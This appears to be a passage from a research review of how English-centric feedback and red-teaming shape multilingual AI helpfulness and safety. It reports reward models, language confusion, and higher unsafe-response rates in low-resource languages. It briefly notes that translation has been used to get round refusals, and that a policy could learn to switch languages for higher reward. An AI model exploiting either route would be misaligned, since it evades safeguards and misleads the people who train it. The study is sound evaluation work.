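The judges were a more mixed group than Anthropic's, with 41 percent white, 27 percent Black and 15 percent Hispanic respondents. That mix probably helped them judge insults aimed at American minorities. It probably helped less with insults aimed at Indian castes, since 1 percent described themselves as Indian and 11 percent as Asian.

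DeepMind recruited the raters for its 2022 assistant Sparrow in the United Kingdom, and they too worked in English. Meta paid for over a million comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. In its paper on the model, Meta doesn't say which countries the annotators lived in, but it acknowledges that it concentrated on English data.

### A more diverse pool in the same country

By 2024 researchers were well aware of the problem. In *STAR*, a red-teaming study from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) point out that attacks tend to reflect the attackers' own limited experience, and that most red teaming was in English. They considered gender and ethnicity when recruiting their 313 participants, but all lived in the United States, for what the researchers call logistical reasons, and attacked the model only in English.

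STAR provides some evidence on whether a rater's background matters. Members and non-members of particular groups, defined by race, gender or both, judged conversations that attacked those groups. Members found that the model had broken the rule against hate speech in 50 percent of cases, and non-members in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If Americans of different backgrounds disagree this much about hate speech, people in different countries may well disagree more, although STAR did not test that.

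The attackers' backgrounds made no clear difference. People attacking their own group got the model to break the intended rule 26 percent of the time, and people attacking another group 29 percent. But STAR's instructions specified which group each attacker should target, so the result shows how well people carry out an assigned attack. It doesn't address the gap in Anthropic's data, which comes from attacks that nobody thought of.

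Weidinger and colleagues also sorted samples of conversations by topic. Among real conversations that users of a commercial model had flagged as bad, 954 of 3,165 fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with 20 of 3,767 Anthropic attacks. Most of the Anthropic attacks were about crime, malicious requests and explicit fiction. The comparison is imperfect because users flag unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones, and the models were different. It still suggests that paid attackers are a poor guide to what goes wrong in ordinary use, even leaving aside differences in language and country.

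STAR's method could be extended to other countries fairly easily. Its software generates each attacker's instructions from a template, and the researchers suggest replacing "race" with "caste" where that fits better. This would give attackers a relevant topic, but the project would still need people who can recognize caste insults.

### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-4

OpenAI acknowledged a similar skew in GPT-4, released in March 2023. In footnote 27 of the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI writes that it designed, built and tested its measures to reduce harmful behavior mostly in English and "with a US-centric point of view". It adds that both the pretraining data and the alignment data were mostly in English. OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards carried over to other languages, but it had not tested this robustly and expected errors.

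This is the most direct statement from a developer that the skew extended beyond the prompts to the safeguards and the tests. It is also vague, because "a majority" could mean 55 percent or 99 percent.

OpenAI tested its next major model, GPT-4o, much more widely in 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Such a group can find failures in those languages, but training a model to correct them may take far more examples than the group can write.

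### How other models could inherit the skew

Preferences from one round of data collection can affect the next. After its first round, Anthropic trained a reward model on the early comparisons. In the next stage, the assistant usually wrote 16 answers, and workers saw only those the reward model scored highest. About 52,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came from this stage. If the early workers disliked a formal, deferential style that many Japanese users would expect, the reward model would tend to give such answers low scores, and later workers would rarely get the chance to prefer them.

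Other developers could inherit the same preferences because Anthropic published both the helpfulness and the red-teaming data. Meta, for example, added Anthropic's comparisons to its own when it trained the reward models for Llama 2. Reusing them makes sense because good comparisons are expensive. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the red-teaming data alone cost at least $60,000 in crowdworker pay and at least ten times as much in total.

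The published data give developers little information for correcting their skew. Each attack includes an anonymous worker number and the name of the platform, so a developer could give less weight to the 50 most active attackers. But Anthropic collected the survey answers separately, so nobody can give more weight to, say, the Hispanic workers. Reweighting also could not add prompts that no one wrote.

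From 2023 on, developers also replaced human judges with AI models. In UltraFeedback, a well-known public dataset, GPT-4 scored several models' answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Other developers then trained their models to prefer the answers GPT-4 had scored higher. Any bias GPT-4 had acquired from its mostly English training could reach these models even if no American raters took part.

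An AI judge's bias also differs from ordinary noise in the data. Suppose the judge chooses between two answers with a probability given by the same function as in the reward model's loss:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(\Delta q + b)$$

Here Δ*q* is how much better answer A is for the person who asked, and *b* is the judge's bias for or against its style. If A follows Indonesian custom and is better for an Indonesian user by 0.5, but the judge's bias is −1, the judge prefers A only 38 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these choices learns to rank A lower. More comparisons don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of Δ*q* + *b*. With human raters from many countries, *b* would vary and might partly cancel out. A single AI judge is likely to apply much the same bias to all 64,000 prompts.

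*b* could be small for GPT-4, but it would have to be measured. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on an enormous amount of text before anyone ranked its answers, and it can probably answer more questions about Indonesian customs or Nigerian exam registration than most crowdworkers in Ohio. Its judgments on questions of fact may well be less skewed than theirs. Its judgments on taste and manners are more doubtful because they depend more on the people who ranked its answers.

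## Helpfulness in other languages after mostly English feedback

InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French, although hardly any of its training prompts were in French. Ouyang and colleagues give one example, a French request for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story in French, whereas the base model, GPT-3, continued with three more story requests, as if the prompt were the first item in a list.

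One story is weak evidence, and Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the behavior, although they did not select the best of several answers. The request ended with "en français", which French speakers rarely need to add. The researchers noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but they did not count the cases. RLHF also lowered the model's score on a test of French-to-English translation, and InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on translation after OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training.

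### How English feedback could help a Turkish user

Suppose a labeler compares two English answers to a request for a packing list. One answer is a list, and the other is a paragraph about the history of luggage. The labeler picks the list, and training raises its score. This comparison can also change how the model answers a request in Turkish, even though it contains no Turkish.

Training a model mostly on English feedback can also make it more helpful in other languages, such as Turkish. This cross-lingual transfer relies on the languages sharing an internal representation. The base model also has to know Turkish already, since feedback on English answers adds no Turkish words or grammar. General habits can carry over, such as answering a request instead of continuing it, keeping to a word limit and stopping at the end of the answer.

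Comparisons of English answers can't train a reward model on distinctions that English doesn't make. For example, Turkish has two words for "you", the familiar *sen* and the polite *siz*, and a labeler who compares English answers never has to choose between them. The reward model may also fail to penalize clumsy Turkish, or give a high score to a confident answer that gets a Turkish tax deadline wrong.

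It may also score an answer well even though it is in the wrong language. As a simplification, the score can be split into a part *q* for the content and an offset *c* for the language of the answer:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c_{\text{language of } y}$$

If both answers are in English, the offset cancels in the difference that the loss uses:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = q(x,y_w) - q(x,y_l)$$

English pairs therefore leave the offsets free to take almost any value. They start to matter when the policy answers a French prompt sometimes in English and sometimes in French:

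$$r(x,y_{\text{En}}) - r(x,y_{\text{Fr}}) = q(x,y_{\text{En}}) - q(x,y_{\text{Fr}}) + c_{\text{En}} - c_{\text{Fr}}$$

If the reward model scores an English answer one point higher than a French one with the same content, reinforcement learning makes English answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could have the same effect more directly, since nearly all the example answers were presumably in English. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model would then help preserve the tendency to answer in English. Either cause could explain what Ouyang and colleagues saw.

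### How often assistants answered in the wrong language

Two years later, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, counted such answers. They gave a range of assistants 2,600 prompts in 15 languages. Some of the prompts were native and others translated. A program then identified the language of each line, and an answer passed only if every line was in the language of the prompt. These are some of the pass rates, in percent:

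| Model | All 15 languages | Spanish | German | Japanese | Arabic | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 98.3 | 31.0 | 10.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

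The test used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belongs to the family of models behind the original ChatGPT. By then OpenAI had nearly eliminated the behavior, at least in these languages. Meta had concentrated on English data for Llama 2, which failed on every Korean prompt, mostly because the Llama models tended to respond in English.

Llama 3 passed only 31 percent of the German prompts, while its successor of the same size passed all of them. A lack of German text probably doesn't explain the low score, because German is a high-resource language. The failures seem more likely to reflect an unwanted tendency, which is easier to correct than missing knowledge. Meta changed several things between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show which changes helped.

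Smaller experiments also suggest that switching to English is a habit. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), a small Llama 3 model without multilingual instruction training often switched languages in the middle of its answers, usually to English. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), preference tuning with wrong-language answers as the rejected ones reduced the problem without significantly lowering scores on a Korean question-answering test. The equations above predict this, because the offsets don't cancel when a pair has one answer in each language.

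Even the better assistants used the wrong language more often when an English instruction asked for an answer in another language. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered these prompts in the requested language 89.8 percent of the time, and OpenAI's later GPT-4o did so 92.4 percent of the time. These pass rates don't measure the quality of the answers, since an answer full of errors still passes if it is in the right language.

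### Reward models on translated questions

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can recognize a good answer in other languages, using an English test translated into 23 languages with Google Translate. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model has to give the better answer the higher score. People checked the translations, and the researchers removed prompts that make little sense outside English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

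Reward models that output a score, like the one behind InstructGPT, performed more than 8 percent worse on average than they did in English. Performance fell about as much for models trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as scores. Gureja and colleagues also asked general chat models such as GPT-4 Turbo to pick the better answer, and their performance fell only 3 percent.

The averages measure helpfulness less directly than they seem to. Of the 2,869 items in each language, 703 are chat requests, 736 test safety, and the rest, about half, are programming and math problems, where a correct answer is correct in any language. The ten best models lost an average of only 2.3 points of accuracy on these problems, but two of them lost more than 20 points on the easier chat requests.

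Some models also did much worse in particular languages. A reward model from Ivison and colleagues picked the better answer 75 percent of the time in Portuguese but only 56 percent in Hindi, not far above chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 82 and 85 percent in every language.

In translated tests, a translation error can also look like an error by the reward model. When Gureja and colleagues switched from Google Translate to a weaker translation system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. They also found cases where a native speaker preferred a different answer from the one labeled better in English, and note that the test doesn't cover cultural preferences.

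### Rewards from one language, answers in another

A reward model can make mistakes and still be useful for training, so Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on judgments in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They used original human ratings, not translations, for summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and for conversations in English, Spanish and Russian.

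They used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. In the other, called best-of-*n*, the model writes many answers and returns the one with the highest score. Human judges then compared the results with answers from the SFT model alone, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement. These are the win rates for Spanish answers:

| Language of the reward model | Summaries, best-of-*n* | Summaries, reinforcement learning | Conversation, best-of-*n* |
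|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.4% | 65.9% | 52.0% |
| Spanish | 69.0% | 62.7% | 56.4% |

For summaries, English judgments helped about as much as Spanish ones. In conversation, which is closer to what an assistant does, the English reward model brought no clear improvement. The judges saw only about 100 examples for each best-of-*n* result, so the 52 percent figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The Spanish reward model didn't do much better, so the language mismatch can't be the whole problem.

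AI judges gave more favorable results for the same Spanish conversations. Google's PaLM 2 preferred the answers chosen with the English reward model 65 percent of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 58 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues consider the AI judges reliable because they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Even so, an experiment that used only PaLM 2 as a judge would have shown a solid gain in Spanish.

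The conversation reward models may also have learned something quite shallow. On held-out Spanish conversations, the English reward model predicted people's choices 68.4 percent of the time, while a rule based only on answer length got 68.1 percent. On Russian conversations, the English model reached 76.3 percent and the Russian model 64.4 percent, but the English model had trained on 22,076 comparisons and the Russian model on only 2,627. A large set of English judgments can apparently train a better reward model than a small set of native ones.

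Wu and colleagues suggest another reason why a foreign reward model sometimes works better. A reward model trained on Spanish may learn to favor certain Spanish words that happened to appear in good answers, and a Spanish policy can then raise its score by overusing them. An English reward model is less likely to have this flaw. To test this explanation, they predicted the reward models' scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65 percent of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63 percent when it scored another, a very small difference in the expected direction.

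The models Wu and colleagues tested also had a better starting point than InstructGPT, which had very few French examples of any kind. Each model had first trained on example answers in the language of the test. When the researchers replaced these with machine translations, the best-of-*n* results became much worse, partly because the translated examples came from different kinds of text. All six languages also have plenty of text for pretraining. The researchers expect less transfer where a good answer depends on culture.

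### English judgments against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, asked whether a developer should translate English comparisons before training on them. They took 86,000 synthetic English comparisons and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version and tested it on translated questions like those in M-RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in percent for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.2, with the model trained on translations first and the one trained on English second:

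| Test language | Chat | Reasoning | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.1 / 86.3 | 65.5 / 72.4 | 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Italian | 75.4 / 83.0 | 65.7 / 75.1 | 73.0 / 79.0 |
| Korean | 69.6 / 69.8 | 60.1 / 73.0 | 67.3 / 71.6 |
| Chinese | 68.7 / 54.7 | 52.6 / 79.3 | 65.6 / 70.2 |

The English-trained reward model has the higher average in every language. In Chinese, however, it scored 27 points higher in reasoning but 14 points lower in chat, where it did little better than guessing. Reward models built on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the model that is worse at judging ordinary Chinese conversation.

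The experiment compares English with machine-translated English, and translation errors may account for part of the English advantage. It doesn't show how either would compare with Chinese speakers' judgments of answers written in Chinese.

Hong and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the networks. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five resulting internal states in a matrix with singular values σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ σ<sub>5</sub>. They then computed

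$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}$$

If *f* is close to 1, the five states are nearly parallel, and the network has lost most of what distinguished the languages. Training on English changed *f* least from its value in the original model, and training on Korean pushed it closest to 1. So transfer may depend on both a shared representation and the distinctions between languages that the reward model learned in pretraining, which English training seems to damage least. This is a correlation across only a few models, so other explanations are possible.

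In a final experiment, the researchers used the reward models to choose training pairs for a Qwen2.5 assistant in each of the four languages. The English reward model raised the assistant's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. It tied with the reward model trained on translations in Chinese and did better than it in the other three languages. An AI model judged these answers too, so the gain may be smaller for human readers.

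Scores also depend heavily on the translation. GPT-4o scored 79.8 percent on Gureja and colleagues' Chinese questions but only 72.1 percent on Hong and colleagues', although both sets come from the same English test. Differences in filtering and instructions may also have contributed to the gap. Either way, a gap of a few points between two languages on a single translated test is weak evidence of a real difference.

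### Newer reward models

The gap on these tests has since become much smaller. In *MR3* (2025), Anugraha, Hung and colleagues trained judges on examples in 72 languages. Their best judge scored 89.2 percent on M-RewardBench and 90.8 percent on the English original. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the general model they started from, already scored 88.5 and 89.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 test, scored only 83.5 percent outside English. Most of the progress came with better general models, and the multilingual training added less than a point on M-RewardBench.

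English preference judgments also seem to transfer better to other languages when the reward model starts from a good multilingual base model. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a Skywork reward model that started from the multilingual Qwen3 and learned preferences only from English comparisons. The reward model scored 88.2 percent across the 23 languages.

They used it to train two small assistants, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter model from the Aya series. Each assistant wrote 64 answers to every prompt, in English and in translations into six other European languages. The researchers then paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for DPO. According to one AI judge, both tuned assistants beat their earlier versions in all seven languages, with win rates between 54 and 66 percent. With a second judge, the gains were mostly smaller, and the Aya model fell slightly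 below 50 percent in Danish and English. EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each separately.

This is encouraging for European languages written in the Latin alphabet, the only ones Zhang and colleagues tested. They used no human judges. The prompts were translations, so the experiment shows little about requests that only people in a certain country would make.

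The same reward model performed worse on questions about culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared reward models' scores when the language of a culture-related prompt changed. Consistency was low for most prompt languages. The Skywork model was most consistent in Chinese and showed bias in other languages, while two reward models pretrained mostly on English favored English.

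### Which language gets the higher score

Accuracy on pairs can't reveal the language offsets, because both answers in a pair are in the same language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured them by comparing scores for the same prompts and answers across 23 languages, including English. It tested four reward models and four chat models acting as judges.

The reward models gave the lowest average scores to English and some of the highest to Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew. Scores tended to rise as a language's share of web text fell, with a rank correlation of −0.81. When the researchers accepted every answer above a single cutoff, acceptance rates differed by as much as 43 points between languages, even where accuracy on pairs was above 90 percent. They suspect that the models give higher scores when they are less certain. Statistical tests partly supported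 this, but language still affected scores after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

The offset does not always favor English, although the worry about InstructGPT would suggest that it does. For most preference tuning, it may not matter. If every answer to a Hindi prompt is in Hindi, they all get the same offset and their ranking doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they compared answers within one language. The offset matters when the policy can switch languages, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could learn to switch for a higher reward. It also matters for filters with a fixed cutoff, including safety filters.

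Zhou and colleagues translated each prompt along with its answer, so they did not test how a reward model scores an English answer to a Hindi question. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) comes closer to this test by having AI judges choose between an English answer and one in the language of the question. Some judges, such as Aya Expanse 32B, almost always chose English, while others almost always chose the language of the question. The bias evidently depends on the judge, so a developer would have to measure it for each one.

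### From reward models to helpful answers

A reward model's accuracy is only indirect evidence about the assistant it helps to train. Gureja and colleagues point out that they did not test whether a better score on M-RewardBench leads to better assistants. The more direct tests of assistants measure quite different things:

| Test | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| m-ArenaHard | Answer open-ended requests, which an AI judge compares with another model's answers | Helpfulness, as far as the judge can recognize it |
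| Language Confusion Benchmark | Answer requests in 15 languages | Only whether the answer is in the right language |
| INCLUDE | Answer multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages | Knowledge |
| MGSM | Solve math word problems in 11 languages | Mathematical reasoning |

An assistant can pass tests like the last two without writing a good paragraph, yet developers often report scores on them as evidence that a model works well in many languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compared such scores with the preferences of users who rated answers on the website LMArena. The two rankings differed, most of all in how they placed versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning.

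Anugraha and colleagues found both kinds of result for one assistant, Qwen3-30B. It solved 90.5 percent of the problems in a math test covering 55 languages. On m-ArenaHard, it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 49.1 percent of the time in English but only 39.1 percent on average across 23 languages. If that average includes English and counts each language equally, the win rate outside English was about 38.6 percent.

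This gap of about ten points is relative to GPT-4.1 mini, so if GPT-4.1 mini also writes worse answers in other languages, Qwen's real decline is larger. GPT-4.1 mini was also the judge and always saw its own answer first, which probably helped it. If that advantage was greater outside English, Qwen's decline is smaller than it looks.

AI judges make more mistakes outside English. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini identified the better answer 78.8 percent of the time in English and 72.8 percent in Chinese. The strongest of the four judges, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 90.5 and 87.8 percent. Translation into Chinese changed 11 to 14 percent of the judges' decisions. But when the judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation and didn't call it a tie, all four chose the Chinese one more often, so they had no general preference for English.

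Qwen3-30B is a medium-sized model from July 2025, so its results are a poor guide to the strongest assistants of late 2026. Those assistants probably have a smaller gap, given the rapid progress on wrong-language answers and on M-RewardBench, at least in the roughly two dozen languages that most of these tests cover. That progress is much weaker evidence about Yoruba or Javanese, which appear in neither test.

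## Refusals and harmful answers in other languages

Developers teach AI assistants to refuse harmful requests by training them on examples of such requests. For the early assistants, most of these examples were in English, including those from Anthropic's US-only red team. OpenAI also tested GPT-4's safeguards mostly in English. If refusals carry over poorly to other languages, an assistant may refuse a request in English but fulfill the same request in Bengali.

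InstructGPT offers little evidence on this because OpenAI did not train it to refuse, and it usually followed harmful instructions. The early evidence comes from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### How researchers measure a safety gap

In a typical test, researchers translate harmful requests into several languages and send every version to the same model. A person or an AI judge decides whether each answer is harmful, often after a program has translated it into English. The share of harmful answers is called the unsafe-response rate, and the safety gap is the difference between this rate in English and in another language.

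The result depends on how researchers count answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sent GPT-4 harmful requests in Kamba, a Kenyan language. By their figures, about 47 of every 100 answers were refusals, 18 were harmful, and 35 were irrelevant, such as nonsense or a repetition of the request. Three different rates follow from these counts:

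| Counting rule | Rate in Kamba |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers, out of all answers | 18% |
| Harmful answers, out of harmful answers and refusals | 28% |
| Everything except refusals, out of all answers | 53% |

The first rule measures how much harmful text a model produces. Shen and colleagues use the second, which measures how often the model fails to refuse a request it has understood. The third counts garbled text as unsafe, so a model appears most dangerous in the languages it writes worst.

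*IndicSafe* (2026) gave ten models culturally grounded prompts in 12 Indic languages. Of the 60,000 answers, 18.7 percent were judged unsafe and another 12.4 percent ambiguous. Even if all the other judgments were correct, the true share of unsafe answers could be anywhere from 18.7 to 31.1 percent.

A judge can also create a gap where none exists. Let *u* be the true share of harmful answers, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

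$$\text{measured rate} = u\,s + (1-u)\,f$$

Suppose 2 percent of a model's English answers and 2 percent of its Hausa answers are harmful, and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless English answers and 10 percent of the harmless Hausa ones, the measured rates are about 3 percent in English and 12 percent in Hausa.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of safety. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) had people check 100 answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed. GPT-4 was wrong about 76 of them, and in 70 of those cases it had called a safe answer unsafe.

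Translation errors can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. A clumsy translation may hide the danger in a request from the model, or it may make the request harmless. A model can also look safe because it is poor at a language. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, dropped a set of copyright requests from a six-language test of a small Llama model. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, which would have made it look safer in Yoruba.

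### ChatGPT and three other models in ten languages

Wang and colleagues built XSafety, a test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. It covers 14 kinds of safety problem, such as insults, crime and mental health, with 200 prompts for each. The prompts for 13 of these came from a Chinese test, from which the researchers removed prompts specific to China. Professional translators corrected Google Translate's versions of the prompts in two rounds.

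They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Google's PaLM 2, the chat version of Llama 2, and Vicuna, an open model built on the first Llama. ChatGPT judged most of the answers. These are the unsafe-response rates in percent; Llama 2 did not support Arabic or Bengali:

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
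| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| German | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Russian | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Arabic | 9.2 | 17.4 | – | 56.6 |
| Japanese | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |

Every model was safest in English. ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers was 9 percentage points lower than PaLM 2's in English but only 3 points lower on average in the other languages, and in Bengali it was much higher.

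ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 8.1 percent of the Chinese prompts and 1.0 percent of the English ones. Badly translated prompts are unlikely to explain the difference, because in 13 of the 14 sets the Chinese prompts were the originals and the English ones were translations. However, the judge read the Chinese answers in English translation, which could have added errors.

The judge is a more serious concern. People agreed with it in 88.5 percent of 1,400 cases, so its error rate was about as large as several of the gaps in the table. ChatGPT scored only 1 percent in English, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged many of its English answers. But it could have made that mistake more often in other languages, and Wang and colleagues give only its overall accuracy.

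One of the 14 sets also tests understanding more than caution. The model must identify which of two actions is unsafe, such as using antifreeze or a blanket to keep warm. A model that guesses gets half of these questions wrong, which adds 3.6 points to its overall rate, about a quarter of ChatGPT's average gap of 15 points.

The researchers also told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. On three of the harder sets, the average rate of harmful answers in Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian fell from 16.8 to 9.7 percent. It fell from 13.0 to 2.7 percent in Russian but only from 23.7 to 20.3 percent in Japanese. ChatGPT had apparently learned to refuse many of these requests in English, and the instruction led it to refuse some of them in other languages too.

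### GPT-4 in low-resource languages

The XSafety languages are all widely used. Shen and colleagues also tested languages with much less text online and found a larger gap there. GPT-4's unsafe-response rate was between 0 and 2 percent in nine high-resource languages, including Chinese, Dutch and Turkish, and between 25 and 38 percent in nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Javanese and Urdu.

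The rates of harmful answers in low-resource languages average 30 percent, although the paper's introduction gives 35 percent. Both figures exclude irrelevant answers, which made up about a quarter of GPT-4's output in these languages. With irrelevant answers included in the total, about 22 percent of its output was harmful, so the gap is large either way.

Shen and colleagues used one translation model in both directions and had GPT-4 judge the translated answers. They could not afford a thorough human check, so the exact rates for languages such as Luo and Kamba are doubtful. Still, the errors would have to be extremely common to turn a true rate of 1 percent into 30 percent. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that people have also used translation to get around refusals.

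### The claim about RLHF

Shen and colleagues also originated the claim that RLHF reduces harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages but only about 20 percent in low-resource ones. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) repeats the claim but credits it to a different paper.

The claim comes from an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Shen and colleagues translated Anthropic's published preference data into nine languages and used it, together with the English original, to train the base model. They first applied supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. They also tested Meta's own chat version. The table gives average unsafe-response rates, in percent, for five high-resource languages (including English) and five low-resource ones:

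| Llama 2 version | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on translated data | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| The same, followed by RLHF on translated data | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

The claim is based on the last row. The rate for Meta's chat model was 41.8 points lower than the base model's in high-resource languages and 23.4 points lower in low-resource ones. The published figures of 45 and 20 probably come from swapping the two starting rates, since 80.4 − 35.6 is 44.8 and 77.4 − 57.0 is 20.4. They are also percentage points, not percentages. In relative terms, the rate fell by 54 percent in high-resource languages and 29 percent in low-resource ones.

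The corrected figures still show a much larger benefit in high-resource languages. But they don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta had also used supervised fine-tuning, and it did not publish the languages of its safety data. In Shen and colleagues' own experiment, adding RLHF to supervised fine-tuning made the model less safe.

The comparison also depends on whether harmful answers are counted as a share of all answers or only of relevant ones. In high-resource languages, only 33 percent of the base model's answers were relevant, compared with 91 percent of the chat model's. Multiplying the average rates of relevance and harm suggests that harmful answers made up roughly 26 percent of all the base model's answers and 32 percent of the chat model's. In low-resource languages the figures are about 20 and 21 percent. Meta's training made the model much more likely to refuse a request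 it understood, but the model also gave relevant answers to far more requests, including harmful ones.

### Pretraining or alignment

The base model was about equally unsafe in both groups of languages, so the gap opened during alignment training. Shen and colleagues nevertheless trace it to pretraining. They used the same amount of translated safety data for every language, and a gap of 12 to 13 points still appeared. Supervised fine-tuning on data in a single low-resource language did not help in that language either.

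The reward model's accuracy suggests the same thing. It identified the better answer 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in low-resource ones, no better than guessing. If Llama 2 was trained on too little Igbo or Kamba text to understand the answers, comparisons in those languages could teach the reward model very little.

A weakness of this argument is that the languages had equal amounts of data, but not necessarily data of equal quality. A translation model probably translates into Kamba much worse than into French, and poor translations could have ruined the safety examples even if the base model knew the language well.

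A more direct test gave little support to the pretraining explanation. Shen and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. The unsafe-response rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not change. The experiments cast doubt on whether machine-translating English safety data is enough, but they don't show that more pretraining text would solve the problem.

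### Smaller gaps in newer models

By mid-2026, some tests of leading models no longer showed the gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on safety, using 670 English prompts and a set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. The other 12 models averaged 0.03 lower on the four-language set than on the English prompts.

That set includes English, so the average drop in the other three languages was slightly larger, about 0.04. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by 0.16, from 0.65 in English to an average of about 0.49 in the other three. Scores differed much more between models than between languages, and Mistral Large scored only 0.20 even in English. The perfect scores also mean the test was too easy to reveal any remaining gap between languages in the two best models.

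Small open models, which people can run on their own computers, still give more unsafe answers in some other languages than in English. Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 across those five languages.

A statistical test puts the probability of such a split by chance at 0.13 percent, but it treats the 375 answers as independent even though they respond to the same 75 requests in five languages. A small AI model judged the answers, and nobody checked its decisions. Its errors could explain the whole result if it wrongly flagged one in eleven non-English answers and no English ones. Gaikwad did check for translation noise, and requiring two translation systems to roughly agree changed the rates by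 at most 2.4 points.

### Local wording and local settings

Translated requests reflect the dangers their original writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that such requests miss harms rooted in other cultures, and that few safety tests have been written for African languages. They cite a study in which a model, responding in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe. An English list of forbidden requests would be unlikely to include that case, since a person asking about a local product may have no harmful intent.

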